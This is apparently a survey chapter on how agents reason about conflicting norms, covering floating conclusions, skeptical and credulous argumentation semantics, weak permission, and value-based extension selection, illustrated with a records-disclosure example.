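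Prakken treats conflicting testimony in the same way. Suppose John says that the suspect stabbed the victim, and Bob says the suspect shot the victim. Both accounts imply that the suspect killed the victim. He adds a rule that two witnesses who contradict each other undercut each other, so neither statement is a reason to believe what the witness said, and both arguments fail before they reach the common conclusion.

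Prakken also gives a floating conclusion that he thinks a skeptic should accept. Brygt Rykkje was born in the Netherlands, which suggests that he is Dutch, but he has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. The Dutch and the Norwegians both tend to like ice skating, so he probably does too. The generalizations about birthplace and name conflict over his nationality, but that gives no reason to doubt the samples they are based on.

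Knowing when to add a hidden assumption is difficult. Horty compares Mary, who works in Vancouver and whose spouse lives in Toronto, with Carol, who works in College Park, Maryland, and whose spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. People tend to live where they work and where their spouse lives. It seems reasonable to conclude that Mary lives in one of her two cities, but Carol might easily live in Washington, within commuting distance of both workplaces, even though the two cases have the same formal structure. Prakken can add a rule that couples who work in different cities tend to live somewhere in between, but the rule would have to apply to Carol and not to Mary, and the only reason for that is geography.

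### Ten examples and a default

Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, look for a general account of the difference. They collect ten examples from the literature and their own invention, and sort them by whether the floating conclusion seems acceptable:

| Conflicting claims | Shared conclusion | Verdict | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is Dutch, or Norwegian | He likes ice skating | accept | |
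| Susan wants to study in Amsterdam, or in Utrecht | She will have trouble finding housing | accept | |
| A cup is red, or yellow | Its color has a longer wavelength than blue | accept | |
| Mary lives in Toronto, or in Vancouver | She lives in one of the two | accept | |
| Carol lives in College Park, or in Alexandria | She lives in one of the two | reject | She may live in between |
| A cup is red, or yellow | It has a primary color | reject | It may be orange |
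| Nixon is a hawk, or a dove | He is politically extreme | reject | He may be a moderate |
| There will be inflation, or deflation | There will be a downturn | reject | Prices may stay level, and the forecasters lose credibility |
| The money comes from Mother, or from Father | The child inherits half a million dollars | reject | The siblings lose credibility |
| Peter used a knife, or a gun | Peter killed the victim | reject | The witnesses lose credibility |

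Nobody has tested these verdicts in a controlled study. Schuster and colleagues asked people informally, most of them academics, and acknowledge that other groups might answer differently. Horty also says he made no formal survey. The Nixon example is the most contested of the ten. Ginsberg took its conclusion to be obvious, but Schuster and colleagues reject it and report that some people change their minds after hearing the explanation. If a theory is fitted to such answers, some of the evidence for it may come from having explained it to the people asked.

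They test five explanations and find that none covers all ten cases. One, which would have suited obligations, holds that conflicting beliefs cancel each other while conflicting desires do not, because a desire is about how the world should be and does not become less real when another desire opposes it. But the ice-skating case involves only beliefs, and its conclusion still seems acceptable. And if Carol merely wanted to live in each of the two cities, the conclusion that she will live in one of them would remain doubtful. So a floating duty is not safe to accept simply because it concerns what ought to happen.

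Their own proposal combines two of the explanations. A reasoner should accept a floating conclusion by default and reject it in either of two situations:

- A compromise between the conflicting claims is plausible, and the shared conclusion does not follow from the compromise.
- The conflict damages the credibility of the sources as a whole, beyond the point on which they disagree.

The two color examples show why the first exception needs its second part. Orange is a plausible compromise in both. An orange cup would still reflect a longer wavelength than a blue one, but its color would not be primary. In both exceptions, the conflicting claims can all be false, a possibility that Horty said a skeptic may take seriously. Schuster and colleagues expect further exceptions.

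### Witnesses and jurisdictions

Schuster and colleagues do not apply their proposal to rule sources that issue incompatible commands, so we can only infer what it implies for the records example. It seems to imply that the agent should accept the duty to preserve.

If two witnesses to the same event contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a listener has reason to doubt both. Legislatures make laws rather than describe events, so J2's secrecy law does not make it less likely that J1 passed a disclosure law, and both laws can be valid. The exception for discredited sources therefore need not apply. The nearest precedent in this literature is Prakken's remark that conflicting interpretations of a legal norm do not undermine each other, and that a judge need not choose between two interpretations if both imply that someone has committed a tort.

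The difference also shows in the possible outcomes. The agent might be bound only by J1's duty to disclose, only by J2's duty to withhold, by both, or by neither. The duty to preserve follows in the first three cases, and in the third it follows from each duty separately. The siblings' letters cannot both be right, and there is a serious possibility that both are wrong, whereas two statutes in force ordinarily both bind.

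The exception applies again when the agent has reports of a rule instead of the rule itself. Suppose the agent receives two messages, each presented as the client's only instruction. One is to disclose the records and then erase the backups, and the other is to withhold the records and then erase the backups. At least one message misreports the client's instruction, and the agent has no good reason to trust either about the backups.

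The compromise exception can apply to valid laws too. In the earlier example, J1 and J2 each require the single copy to be stored on their own territory. If each also requires whoever must store it there to register it with the national regulator, the duty to register with one regulator or the other floats. But J1 and J2 might settle their dispute by placing the copy in a neutral third country, which would create no duty to register in either place. In the records example, the obvious compromise is to disclose some records and withhold the rest. Each record would then fall under one of the two preservation rules, so the duty to preserve would remain.

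Courts face a similar question about facts. Schuster and colleagues describe a man whom the police stop with stolen jewelry and who says he bought it. Theft and buying stolen goods are both crimes in Germany and the Netherlands. According to their account, German law allows a conviction for the offense with the lesser penalty, because he certainly committed one of them, while Dutch law requires evidence of which one it was. Two legal systems can therefore disagree about whether to accept a floating conclusion, and an agent that answers to both could face conflicting standards of acceptance as well as conflicting duties.

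### The case for leaving floating duties out

In *Defeasible Normative Reasoning*, Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer (2024) prefer to block floating conclusions when reasoning about norms, because conclusions that survive the stricter test are uncontroversial and so give a firm basis for action. They use grounded semantics and show that an agent loses less by doing so than the records example suggests.

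In one example, Wilma has registered for two conferences, and each registration gives her a reason to attend. She has also promised her supervisor that she will attend at least one. The conferences turn out to be on the same day and far apart, so she can't attend both. University policy requires her to apply for funding if she attends either.

One argument for the duty to apply is that she registered for the first conference, so she ought to attend it, so she ought to apply. A parallel argument starts from her registration for the second. The two arguments conflict over which conference she ought to attend, so the duty to apply is a floating conclusion and the grounded extension does not support it.

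The other argument for the duty to apply starts from the promise. Wilma ought to attend at least one conference, and the policy requires an application in either case, so she ought to apply. This argument uses neither of the conflicting duties to attend, so the grounded extension contains it if the logic allows reasoning by cases. The duty to apply is then undisputed even under the strictest form of skeptical acceptance.

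The duty to preserve would have the same protection if the preservation rules depended on acts rather than duties. Suppose J1's rule covered whoever discloses the records and J2's covered whoever withholds them. The agent can only disclose or withhold, so it would have to preserve the records either way, and the argument would not rely on either disputed duty. The duty floats because the actual rules cover whoever *must* disclose and whoever *must* withhold.

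Arieli and colleagues also prove that, in their framework, the grounded extension supports an obligation exactly when the obligation follows from the norms that belong to every largest consistent set of norms. In Wilma's case, these norms are the promise and the two funding rules. An agent can therefore set aside every norm that is missing from at least one largest consistent set and reason from the rest. This is safer than deleting only the two sides of a single deadlock, because it also removes norms that clash with the consequences of either side. The result assumes that norms have no priorities, and it does not hold for every graph. For example, D belongs to every preferred extension of its graph, but the grounded extension is empty.

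*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) argues that skepticism about norms rules out viable obligations prematurely, and defends a credulous approach instead. This objection is strongest against the grounded policy, which can leave an agent with no instruction at all. It also applies to a floating duty like the duty to preserve, which an agent could drop only by ignoring something both jurisdictions require.

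Horty's point about stakes suggests treating floating duties differently according to how bad a mistake would be. If the agent preserves the records when it has no duty to, it wastes some storage, but if it discards them when it does have that duty, it can't get them back. Suppose instead that J1 required the agent to erase its backups as a consequence of disclosing, and J2 required the same as a consequence of withholding. The duty to erase would float in the same way, but acting on it would be irreversible, so it would be worth waiting for the firmer basis that Arieli and colleagues ask for.

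## When the undisputed part gives no instruction: failures of skeptical agents

A skeptical agent that finds no established duty to disclose the records isn't necessarily permitted to withhold them. An act is weakly permitted when there is merely no established obligation against it, and strongly permitted when a norm explicitly allows it. Weak permission is easy to recognize when nobody has made a rule about the records. But J1 and J2 have both made rules, and the only reason neither duty is established is that each blocks the other.

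An agent needs to know what it may do even if it never uses the permission, because permissions can trigger duties. *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Mullins, 2019) illustrates this with three tax rules. The first requires long-term residents of Italy to pay Italian tax on their worldwide income, and the second exempts citizens of certain treaty countries. The third requires people who are exempt for any other reason, and who choose not to pay, to declare where they do pay, so it depends on a weak permission.

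### Sea-Watch 3

In 2019 the Italian government banned the Sea-Watch 3, a ship carrying migrants its crew had rescued at sea, from Italian ports and territorial waters. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, recount that the ship entered Lampedusa's port after a two-week standoff and that the authorities arrested its captain, Carola Rackete. A judge later ordered her release, ruling that the international law of the sea required her actions and prevailed over the government's decree.

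Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, changes some of the facts and supposes that nothing settles which rule prevails. A migrant vessel is in distress in Italy's contiguous zone, a belt of sea just outside its territorial waters, and the Sea-Watch 3 is nearby. The example has three rules:

- r1: Maritime law requires a ship near a vessel in distress to assist it.
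- r2: An Italian decree forbids the Sea-Watch 3 to rescue migrants in this zone.
- r3: Maritime law requires any ship that is permitted not to assist to alert the nearest authorities and keep clear of the rescue area.

Suppose the ship alerts the authorities but stays in the area and eventually helps with the rescue. If the conflict between r1 and r2 yields a weak permission not to assist, r3 applies, and the ship breaks r3 by staying. If the conflict yields no permission, r3 does not apply and the ship has no duty to leave.

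Both answers cause problems. A ship that keeps clear of the rescue area cannot assist. If the permission follows, the crew therefore ends up with an order to do what the decree required, although the decree never outranked maritime law. If the permission does not follow, a skeptical crew has no instruction to assist, refrain, alert anyone or leave.

In the 2023 version of the example, the third rule instead makes it an offense for an Italian authority to force the ship to carry out a rescue that the ship may refuse. A weak permission would then lead to someone's imprisonment because of an unresolved conflict. Governatori and Rotolo argue that criminal law should not allow this, since doubts should favor the accused. They call a weak permission "afflictive" if a punishment depends on it, and propose withholding afflictive permissions and granting the rest. An agent that followed this proposal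 would have to check what a permission triggers before deciding whether it has that permission.

### Why the permission does not follow

Suppose that one applicable norm requires an act, another forbids it, and nothing resolves the conflict. Governatori proves that three standard skeptical semantics (well-founded, grounded and skeptical stable) then yield neither "the act is weakly permitted" nor "omitting the act is weakly permitted".

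To see why, add two arguments to the records example:

- W1: No duty to withhold is established, so the agent may disclose.
- W2: No duty to disclose is established, so the agent may withhold.

A2 attacks W1 because it supports a duty to withhold, and A1 attacks W2 in the same way. These attacks run in one direction only, because the mere absence of a duty is no evidence against it. Leaving out A3, A4 and A5, the graph is:

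A1 ⇄ A2, A2 → W1, A1 → W2

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The stable extensions are {A1, W1}, under which the agent may disclose, and {A2, W2}, under which it may withhold. A skeptic accepts neither permission because each appears in only one extension.

Well-founded semantics evaluates logic programs, which are sets of rules that a computer can run, and sorts statements into true, false and undefined. Governatori writes weak permission as a rule of such a program, where ∼X is the opposite of X:

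permitted(X) ← not obligatory(∼X)

The rule makes X permitted if "obligatory(∼X)" is false. In an unresolved conflict, each obligation holds only if the other fails:

obligatory(p) ← not obligatory(¬p)

obligatory(¬p) ← not obligatory(p)

The program cannot establish that either obligation is true or that either is false. Both stay undefined, and so do the two permissions.

Rewording r3 does not help. Governatori also considers a version that applies to ships for which the obligation to assist "does not hold", and suggests that one could argue the conflict satisfies this condition. But his program expresses the condition as "not obligatory(assist)", the same condition that defines a weak permission not to assist, and it is also undefined under well-founded semantics.

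The result depends on the difference between an undecided duty and one that is out. Anyone who inspects the empty grounded extension can correctly report that it contains no duty to disclose. But inside the graph, W2 can be accepted only if an accepted argument attacks A1, and none does.

Governatori concludes that these semantics cannot properly model full deontic reasoning (reasoning about obligations, prohibitions and permissions). This conclusion also depends on the claim that an unresolved conflict should yield a permission, which Governatori and Mullins defend. They consider three options: both acts are permitted, neither is, or the law has a gap. They reject the second because it would make every course of action illegal, and the third because a judge has to decide whether a rule that depends on the permission applies. *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible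 Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) had earlier allowed a gap, in which two arguments that attack each other leave both conclusions undetermined. The case against a gap is weaker for an agent than for a judge, because an agent can often wait or ask someone.

### A semantics that turns deadlock into permission

Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, propose a semantics that does deliver weak permission. It treats arguments for weak permissions, such as W1 and W2, separately from ordinary arguments built from facts and rules. The agent sorts both kinds into accepted and rejected over several rounds. Call an argument supported if the agent has accepted all the shorter arguments inside it. The agent then applies three tests:

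- It accepts an ordinary argument if the argument is supported and every attacker relies on a step that some supported argument attacks.
- It rejects an ordinary argument if it has rejected a step inside it or if a supported argument attacks it.
- It accepts a weak permission once it has rejected every argument for the contrary duty, and rejects the permission if it has accepted one.

The test for rejection produces the permissions. An attacker has to be supported, but the agent need not have accepted it. A1 and A2 are both supported, so each causes the agent to reject the other, and the agent accepts neither. (The paper's formal definition also accepts a supported argument if the agent has rejected all its attackers. Taken literally, that clause would bring both A1 and A2 back in the next round, but the worked examples do not apply it to such a deadlock.)

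The paper's main example has four abstract norms. Suppose they are all rules of one company:

- n1: The transparency policy requires the agent to disclose a file.
- n2: The privacy policy forbids the agent to disclose it.
- n3: If the agent may disclose the file and may also withhold it, it ought to contact the client.
- n4: The agent ought not to contact the client.

No priority settles the conflict between n1 and n2, but n3 prevails over n4 if both apply. The agent first rejects the arguments from n1 and n2. In the next round it accepts the weak permissions to disclose and to withhold. These permissions satisfy both conditions of n3, so the agent accepts the duty to contact the client. Finally, it rejects n4's ban.

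Skeptical stable semantics gives the opposite instruction. Each stable extension contains only one of the two permissions, so n3 never applies and n4's ban is in both extensions. Under grounded semantics, the ban is undecided by Dung's definition, because the argument from n3 attacks it and nothing in the grounded extension defends it. The earlier argument D for keeping a case open was undecided for the same reason. Governatori and Rotolo write that grounded semantics accepts the ban, but that would contradict their theorem that the new semantics accepts everything in the grounded extension.

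They prove that their semantics always gives exactly one result and never accepts two arguments if one attacks the other. They reject both duties because, if both stood, the legal system would sanction its subjects whatever they did. If a court chose one duty afterwards, it would apply a solution that the subjects could not have known when they acted.

This reasoning concerns norms of a single legal system. Governatori and Rotolo say that norms from different legal systems do not cancel each other. Each obligation should carry the name of its system, and each system can be consistent even though nobody can comply with both. In the records case, the agent then has a duty under J1 to disclose the records and a duty under J2 to withhold them. J1 still forbids withholding and J2 still forbids disclosure, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent may do either.

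### Blocking doubt or passing it on

The semantics also differ in how far a conflict's effects spread. In *A flexible framework for defeasible logics*, a statement is ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its opposite, and the priorities do not resolve the conflict. Suppose a disputed obligation p supports a further obligation q, while a separate rule supports not-q:

- J1 requires disclosure (p), and J2 forbids it (not-p).
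- J1 requires whoever must disclose the records to keep the access log (q).
- The company's privacy policy requires the agent to delete the log (not-q), and nothing ranks this policy against J1's rule on logs.

Under ambiguity blocking, the doubt about p does not carry over to q. The agent has not established the duty to disclose, and the duty to keep the log depends on it, so no effective argument opposes deletion and the agent accepts not-q. Under ambiguity propagation, the argument for keeping the log still counts as an attacker even though the agent does not accept it. Both q and not-q therefore stay disputed, and the agent has no established duty to keep or delete the log.

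Governatori and Rotolo's semantics blocks ambiguity, while grounded semantics propagates it. According to *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011), well-founded semantics also propagates ambiguity, and propagation is a more extreme form of skepticism because it allows fewer conclusions.

Blocking can let a rule decide a question it does not address. If J2 had no secrecy law, the duty to disclose would be established, and J1's rule on logs would be in deadlock with the company's deletion policy. Because J2 forbids disclosure, the duty is not established, so the argument for keeping the log fails and the agent deletes the log, although J2's law does not mention logs.

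Propagation avoids that outcome but can leave many more duties undecided. If J1 attached a chain of ten further duties to disclosure, the single dispute with J2 would leave all ten undecided, along with any unranked rule that contradicted one of them. The company's deletion policy is an example. The policy itself is undisputed, and it conflicts only with a duty that may not exist.

Legal reasoning sometimes needs to both block and propagate ambiguity in the same case. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo's 2023 paper, two equally strong pieces of evidence conflict over whether a defendant was responsible for an act. The defendant is guilty if responsible and presumed innocent otherwise, and anyone wrongly accused is entitled to compensation. If the court blocks the ambiguity, it finds the defendant not guilty and must award compensation, even though the evidence did not show that the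 accusation was wrong. If the court propagates the ambiguity, it avoids the award but also cannot acquit the defendant.

*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) solves this by attaching a standard of proof to a rule's condition. The compensation rule can require "not guilty" to hold under propagation, while blocking is enough for the acquittal. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) likewise argues that a logic needs both procedures, and matches blocking to the standard of proof in civil cases and propagation to proof beyond reasonable doubt. An agent could apply the same method to duties. It could act on a conclusion that holds under blocking when a mistake would do little harm, but delete the access log only if the duty to delete held under propagation.

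### Doing nothing can favor one source

In the records example, an agent that follows the grounded policy encrypts the records and does not disclose them. Its reasoning treats J1 and J2 alike, but doing nothing withholds the records, so it behaves as if J2 ranked higher. The extension {A5} contains no decision about disclosure, so someone auditing the agent's accepted duties will find no sign that it favored J2.

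It may also serve J2 badly. A credulous agent that chose {A2, A4, A5} would withhold the records and preserve them. The grounded agent has no established duty to preserve anything, so it has no reason to stop a scheduled job that erases old records. If the job ran, the agent would violate J1's duty to disclose and also lose records that both jurisdictions require it to preserve. An agent following the shared-conclusion policy would preserve the records but still not disclose them.

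Inaction complies with whichever source requires the current state to continue. If a nightly transfer already sends the records to J1, an agent that does nothing keeps disclosing them, so it obeys J1 and breaches J2. The legal conflict is the same as before, and only the software's starting state has changed. A language model that refuses a request in a contradictory conflict also obeys one source and breaches the other.

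A default rule does not remove this problem. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) suggests that when nobody has told an agent a norm, it should assume that simple acts such as walking are permitted and that sensitive ones, such as sharing certain user information, are prohibited. That is reasonable when no source has ruled on the act. If an agent treats the deadlock between J1 and J2 as though neither had made a rule, a default ban on sharing leads it to follow J2's rule. If it also bans withholding, because J1 forbids that, every available course of action is prohibited.

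### One added rule can suspend a duty

Encryption was the one duty in the records example that even the grounded policy accepted. Suppose the agent now installs a plug-in whose terms of use forbid encryption, and nothing ranks those terms against the company's rules. This adds one argument:

- A7: The plug-in's terms forbid encryption, so the agent ought not to encrypt the records.

A5 and A7 attack each other, and both attacks succeed because the two are unranked. The defeats are:

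A1 ⇄ A2, A1 → A4, A2 → A3, A5 ⇄ A7

The grounded extension shrinks from {A5} to the empty set. There are now four preferred extensions, and no argument belongs to all of them. An agent that follows the grounded policy no longer has any established duties. Under the shared-conclusion policy, only the duty to preserve the records remains.

The plug-in author's rule only had to apply to the case and be unranked against the company's rule. The author did not have to show that the company's rule was invalid or offer a better reason for the new one. A tie is enough for someone who wants the records left unencrypted, because a skeptical agent with no duty to encrypt them may leave them as they are. Getting the agent to perform an act is harder, because the duty to perform it has to be established.

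If the company required whoever must encrypt the records to rotate the keys and test the backups, A7 would suspend both of these duties too. An attacker can therefore weaken a long chain of duties with one rule aimed at the first duty.

Governatori and Rotolo's semantics does not prevent this. An agent that uses it rejects both A5 and A7 and then accepts a weak permission to leave the records unencrypted. Under grounded semantics, the agent has neither that permission nor the duty to encrypt. Because Governatori and Rotolo's semantics blocks ambiguity, an added conflict can activate duties as well as suspend them. In the access-log example, anyone who wanted the log deleted could make that happen by adding an unranked rule against disclosure.

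The company could stop the plug-in with a default priority, stating that its own rules outrank those of any source it has not listed. A7 would then rank strictly below A5, and its attack would fail. This gives an agent's developers a reason to rank sources before conflicts arise and to limit who can add rules. A default priority does not help with J1 and J2, because J2's legislature is entitled to make law and no one has authority to rank J2 below J1. J2 could even pass its secrecy law to suspend duties that J1 imposes.

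### When waiting is the safer mistake

The case for caution is that an omission can be easier to undo than an act. If the agent withholds the records and a court later decides that it should have disclosed them, it can disclose them then, perhaps with a penalty for the delay. If it discloses them and the court decides the other way, it cannot make the recipients forget what they read. The agent breaches J1's rule while it waits, but waiting keeps both outcomes possible. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* similarly suggests that propagation, because it leads to fewer conclusions, may be preferable when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences.

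This argument supports withholding the records because disclosure is irreversible, so it does not support inaction in general. On the Sea-Watch 3, inaction is the irreversible choice, since the people in the water may drown while the crew waits for a ruling.

Waiting also makes sense only if something will settle how J1 and J2 rank, such as a court ruling, a new instruction or a treaty. If nobody is working on the question, an agent that waits is obeying J2 indefinitely. A deadline can also turn waiting into obedience to J2. If J1 needs the records for a hearing on Friday, an agent that is still undecided on Saturday can no longer comply with J1.

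## Picking one coherent answer: credulous choice and its failures

A credulous agent picks one extension, either {A1, A3, A5} or {A2, A4, A5}, and follows all of it without waiting for someone to rank J1 and J2.

"Credulous" can also mean endorsing every conclusion that at least one extension supports. Konieczny, Marquis and Vesic (2015), in *On Supported Inference and Extension Selection in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, consider this policy to have a major drawback because the endorsed arguments can conflict, as the duties to disclose and to withhold do. A list of such conclusions may still help a lawyer who wants to know which positions are defensible.

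Endorsement can guide action only when the extensions differ without clashing. The system in *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) recommends the obligations of all the extensions together if no obligation in one is contrary to an obligation in another. Suppose two sources disagree over whether a request for records is routine or urgent. One extension requires the agent to acknowledge the request, and the other requires it to notify the company's lawyer. The agent can do both and leave the disagreement open. In the earlier records example, the two extensions clash over disclosure, so the agent has to pick one.

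### Coins, conventions and colored graphs

The simplest way to pick is to flip a coin, which needs no information about J1 and J2 and gives each the same chance. A fixed convention, such as following the older statute, gives the same answer every time. An agent may also follow a convention that nobody chose. If its software stops at the first extension it finds, the order of the rules in a file may decide whether it discloses the records.

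*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Johnny Joyce's 2020 master's dissertation, offers a more deliberate procedure. Each norm is a point in a graph, and a line joins any two norms that conflict. The procedure colors the points so that conflicting norms never share a color. The agent then compares the resulting conflict-free sets, one for each color, to find the one with the most important norms. A separate policy determines importance, for example by preferring the higher authority, the more recent norm or the more specific one.

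Joyce proves that the result is always admissible. Every conflict in his graphs runs both ways, so a norm attacks whatever attacks it and needs no other defender. But an admissible set can leave out duties that nothing opposes. In his example, a shop worker's duty to answer the phone immediately conflicts with his duty to serve customers at the register, and his duty to keep company information secret conflicts with his duty to share some of it with a partner company. His duty to go to work each weekday conflicts with none of these. Two colors are enough for the five duties. One color might contain the phone, secrecy and going to work, and the other the register and sharing. If the agent picks the second color as it stands, it drops the duty to go to work. This coloring also offers only two of the four ways to resolve the two conflicts. Joyce also develops variants of the basic method, and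 in the most advanced one a norm can curtail another without eliminating it.

He wants the agent to settle its norms before deployment so that it doesn't have to reason about them while it works. This also means it doesn't pick an answer again at every step.

### Should the house call the police?

Liao and colleagues use values to choose between extensions in their first paper on Jiminy, where a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the parents and the police. The relevant arguments are:

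- Family: A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly, so the house should alert the parents, and once it has done so it should not alert the police.
- Law: A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should alert the police.
- Manufacturer: The company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
- Child: If the marijuana is for a medical purpose, smoking it does not count as illegal.
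- Sensor: An observation shows that the smoking is recreational.

The attacks are:

Family ⇄ Law, Manufacturer ⇄ Law, Child → Law, Sensor → Child

The sensor's argument has no attacker and defeats the child's. That leaves two preferred extensions, {Law, Sensor} and {Family, Manufacturer, Sensor}.

Each norm promotes certain values. The first extension serves legality and health. The second serves responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of customers, and health. Liao and colleagues assume this ranking, from highest to lowest:

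legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good of customers, health

The ranking compares single values, so the house needs a principle that lifts it to sets of values. Let V and W be two such sets, and let v ≥ w mean that v ranks at least as high as w. The paper considers two principles:

- Democratic: V is at least as good as W if for every w in W there is some v in V with v ≥ w.
- Elitist: V is at least as good as W if there is some w in W such that v ≥ w for every v in V.

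When the values are all ranked in a single order, as they are here, the democratic principle compares the highest value in each set and the elitist principle compares the lowest. Only the law's extension contains legality, so only that extension remains under the democratic principle, and the house calls the police. Both extensions contain health, the lowest value, so both remain under the elitist principle, and the house still has to choose between them.

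That tie depends entirely on how the stakeholders labeled their norms. The law's rule against smoking and the family's rule against bad behavior both cite health. The table works out what happens if one of them does not:

| Who cites health | Democratic principle | Elitist principle |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Call the police | No decision |
| Only the law | Call the police | Do not call |
| Only the family | Call the police | Call the police |

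Under the elitist principle, the family could keep the police away by deleting the word "health" from its own norm, without changing what the norm requires. An agent that picks by values therefore needs someone other than the stakeholders to check the labels.

It also needs a ranking of values. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply one, and suggest that users could set the order if the system is not critical. They list the origin of the ranking as an open problem. For J1 and J2, ranking values may raise the same difficulty as ranking the jurisdictions. If J1's rule serves cooperation with investigators and J2's serves confidentiality, ranking one value above the other in effect ranks the jurisdictions.

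### Jiminy without a global ranking

The 2023 version of Jiminy has no overall ranking of stakeholders or values, because the stakeholders may not agree on one. Liao and colleagues compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above another. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* explains that Jiminy works from stored versions of the stakeholders' norms because a device may have to decide in real time and cannot message everyone.

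The new example is a smart speaker whose manufacturer has registered in Norway. The speaker collects data about its users and comes across information about a grave danger to society. The user wants it to protect privacy and also to report such dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. The law requires it to behave lawfully, and requires companies that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Jiminy looks for a recommendation at four levels:

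1. It considers each stakeholder alone. The law supports lawful behavior, the user supports privacy, and the manufacturer supports collecting data without permission. The example treats each pair of these as incompatible.
2. It puts all the arguments into one graph. There are two preferred extensions: collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy.
3. It builds new arguments by combining norms from different stakeholders. According to the manufacturer's norms, registration counts as doing business in Norway, and this triggers the law's GDPR rule. There are now three preferred extensions: behave lawfully, comply with the GDPR and report; collect data and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy.
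4. It applies norms that rank the stakeholders according to context. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. It outranks the user when there is a grave danger, and the user outranks the law when there is none. One extension survives, and the speaker behaves lawfully, complies with the GDPR and reports the danger.

Combining the norms at the third level increased the number of answers from two to three, but it can also reduce the number. In a variant of the example, the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy and does not impose the GDPR. The third level then yields a single extension, so Jiminy doesn't have to rank anyone.

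The fourth level includes a safeguard against stakeholders who promote themselves. Suppose J1 classifies a case as an emergency, a selection norm puts J1 first in emergencies, and J2's classification defeats J1's. Without the safeguard, J1's classification could still survive, because the priority it triggers would protect it from J2's. Jiminy therefore evaluates the classifications before it applies any ranking that depends on them. This works when only one classification defeats the other. If they defeat each other, both survive the first stage, and J1 still ranks itself first in one of the resulting extensions.

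Several extensions can also remain after the fourth level. Liao and colleagues then suggest either leaving the agent free to choose or recommending the obligations of a largest group of extensions that do not clash. They say they cannot definitively answer which extensions to choose. J1 and J2 would reach this point quickly, since nobody has issued a selection norm for them.

### Counting support

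Konieczny and colleagues try to choose between extensions using only the arguments and the attacks between them. One family of criteria compares extensions in pairs. For example, an agent can count the arguments in each extension that the other does not attack, or the attacks each could lose and still be an extension. It then keeps the extensions with the highest score, counted as wins minus losses, a method borrowed from voting theory.

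Another family of methods scores each argument by the number of extensions that contain it. The support of an extension is the list of its arguments' scores. An agent can compare these lists by their sum, their highest score or their lowest score. It can also sort the scores and compare them one position at a time, starting from the highest (leximax) or from the lowest (leximin).

None of these criteria can separate the two extensions in the original records example. The graph looks the same if J1 and J2 trade places, so any method that uses only the arrows must treat them alike.

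The earlier example with a client's contract is less symmetrical, because the contract's argument against disclosure, A6, joins the extension that withholds the records. The criteria now disagree:

| Criterion | {A1, A3, A5}: disclose | {A2, A4, A5, A6}: withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 5 | Withhold |
| Highest score | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Leximax | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | Withhold |
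| Leximin | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | Disclose |

The sum favors withholding because A6 adds one more argument to that side. Leximin favors disclosure because the third-lowest score is 2 on one side and 1 on the other. Neither result reflects the authority of J1 or J2. Under the sum, a contract that ranks below J1 helps to defeat J1, and a source could raise its sum by dividing one rule into several.

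Konieczny and colleagues also propose a policy between skeptical acceptance and endorsement. An agent using it builds candidate sets by adding arguments in order of their scores, leaving out any that conflict with those already in the set. It then accepts the arguments that belong to every candidate set, so the accepted arguments never conflict with each other.

One of their graphs shows the purpose of the intermediate policy. Suppose J1 and J2 have three separate disputes. The agent ought to close its file on J2 if J1 wins all three, and otherwise ought to keep it open. There are eight preferred extensions, seven of which contain the argument for keeping the file open. No argument belongs to all eight, so an agent that requires an argument to be in every extension has no instruction, while an agent following the intermediate policy ought to keep the file open.

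The count of seven out of eight can overstate the support because it gives equal weight to every combination of outcomes. If one jurisdiction must prevail in all three disputes, only two combinations remain, and the file stays open in one of them.

### Agents that pick independently

Suppose several agents work for the same company, and each picks between two extensions without consulting the others. Let p be the probability that an agent picks J1's extension. The probability that n agents all pick the same one is:

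pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one half, two agents disagree half the time, and five all agree in only 1 case out of 16. A strong tendency toward one side helps less than one might expect:

| Number of agents | All agree if p = 0.5 | All agree if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

Disagreement among agents can leave the company worse off than a consistent breach of one law would. Suppose five agents each hold a fifth of the records. J1 requires the company to disclose all of them, and J2 forbids it to disclose any. If each agent independently picks either law with equal probability, all five disclose with probability 1/32 and all five withhold with probability 1/32. With probability 15/16 they split, and the company breaches both laws, whereas a single agent holding all the records would have breached only one.

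An agent without memory has the same problem on its own. If it picks at random between two equally likely sources at each of five linked steps, it follows the same source throughout in 1 case out of 16. A language model that samples its answers can change its pick from one run to the next.

Two steps are enough to breach both sources. Suppose a company has one copy of the records on a server in J1 and another on a server in J2. J1 requires it to keep exactly one copy, in J1, and J2 requires it to keep exactly one copy, in J2. The agent visits each server in turn and decides whether to keep or erase the copy there:

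| Source it follows at the J1 server | Source it follows at the J2 server | Copies left | Sources breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | J1 | One, in J1 | J2 |
| J2 | J2 | One, in J2 | J1 |
| J1 | J2 | Two | Both |
| J2 | J1 | None | Both |

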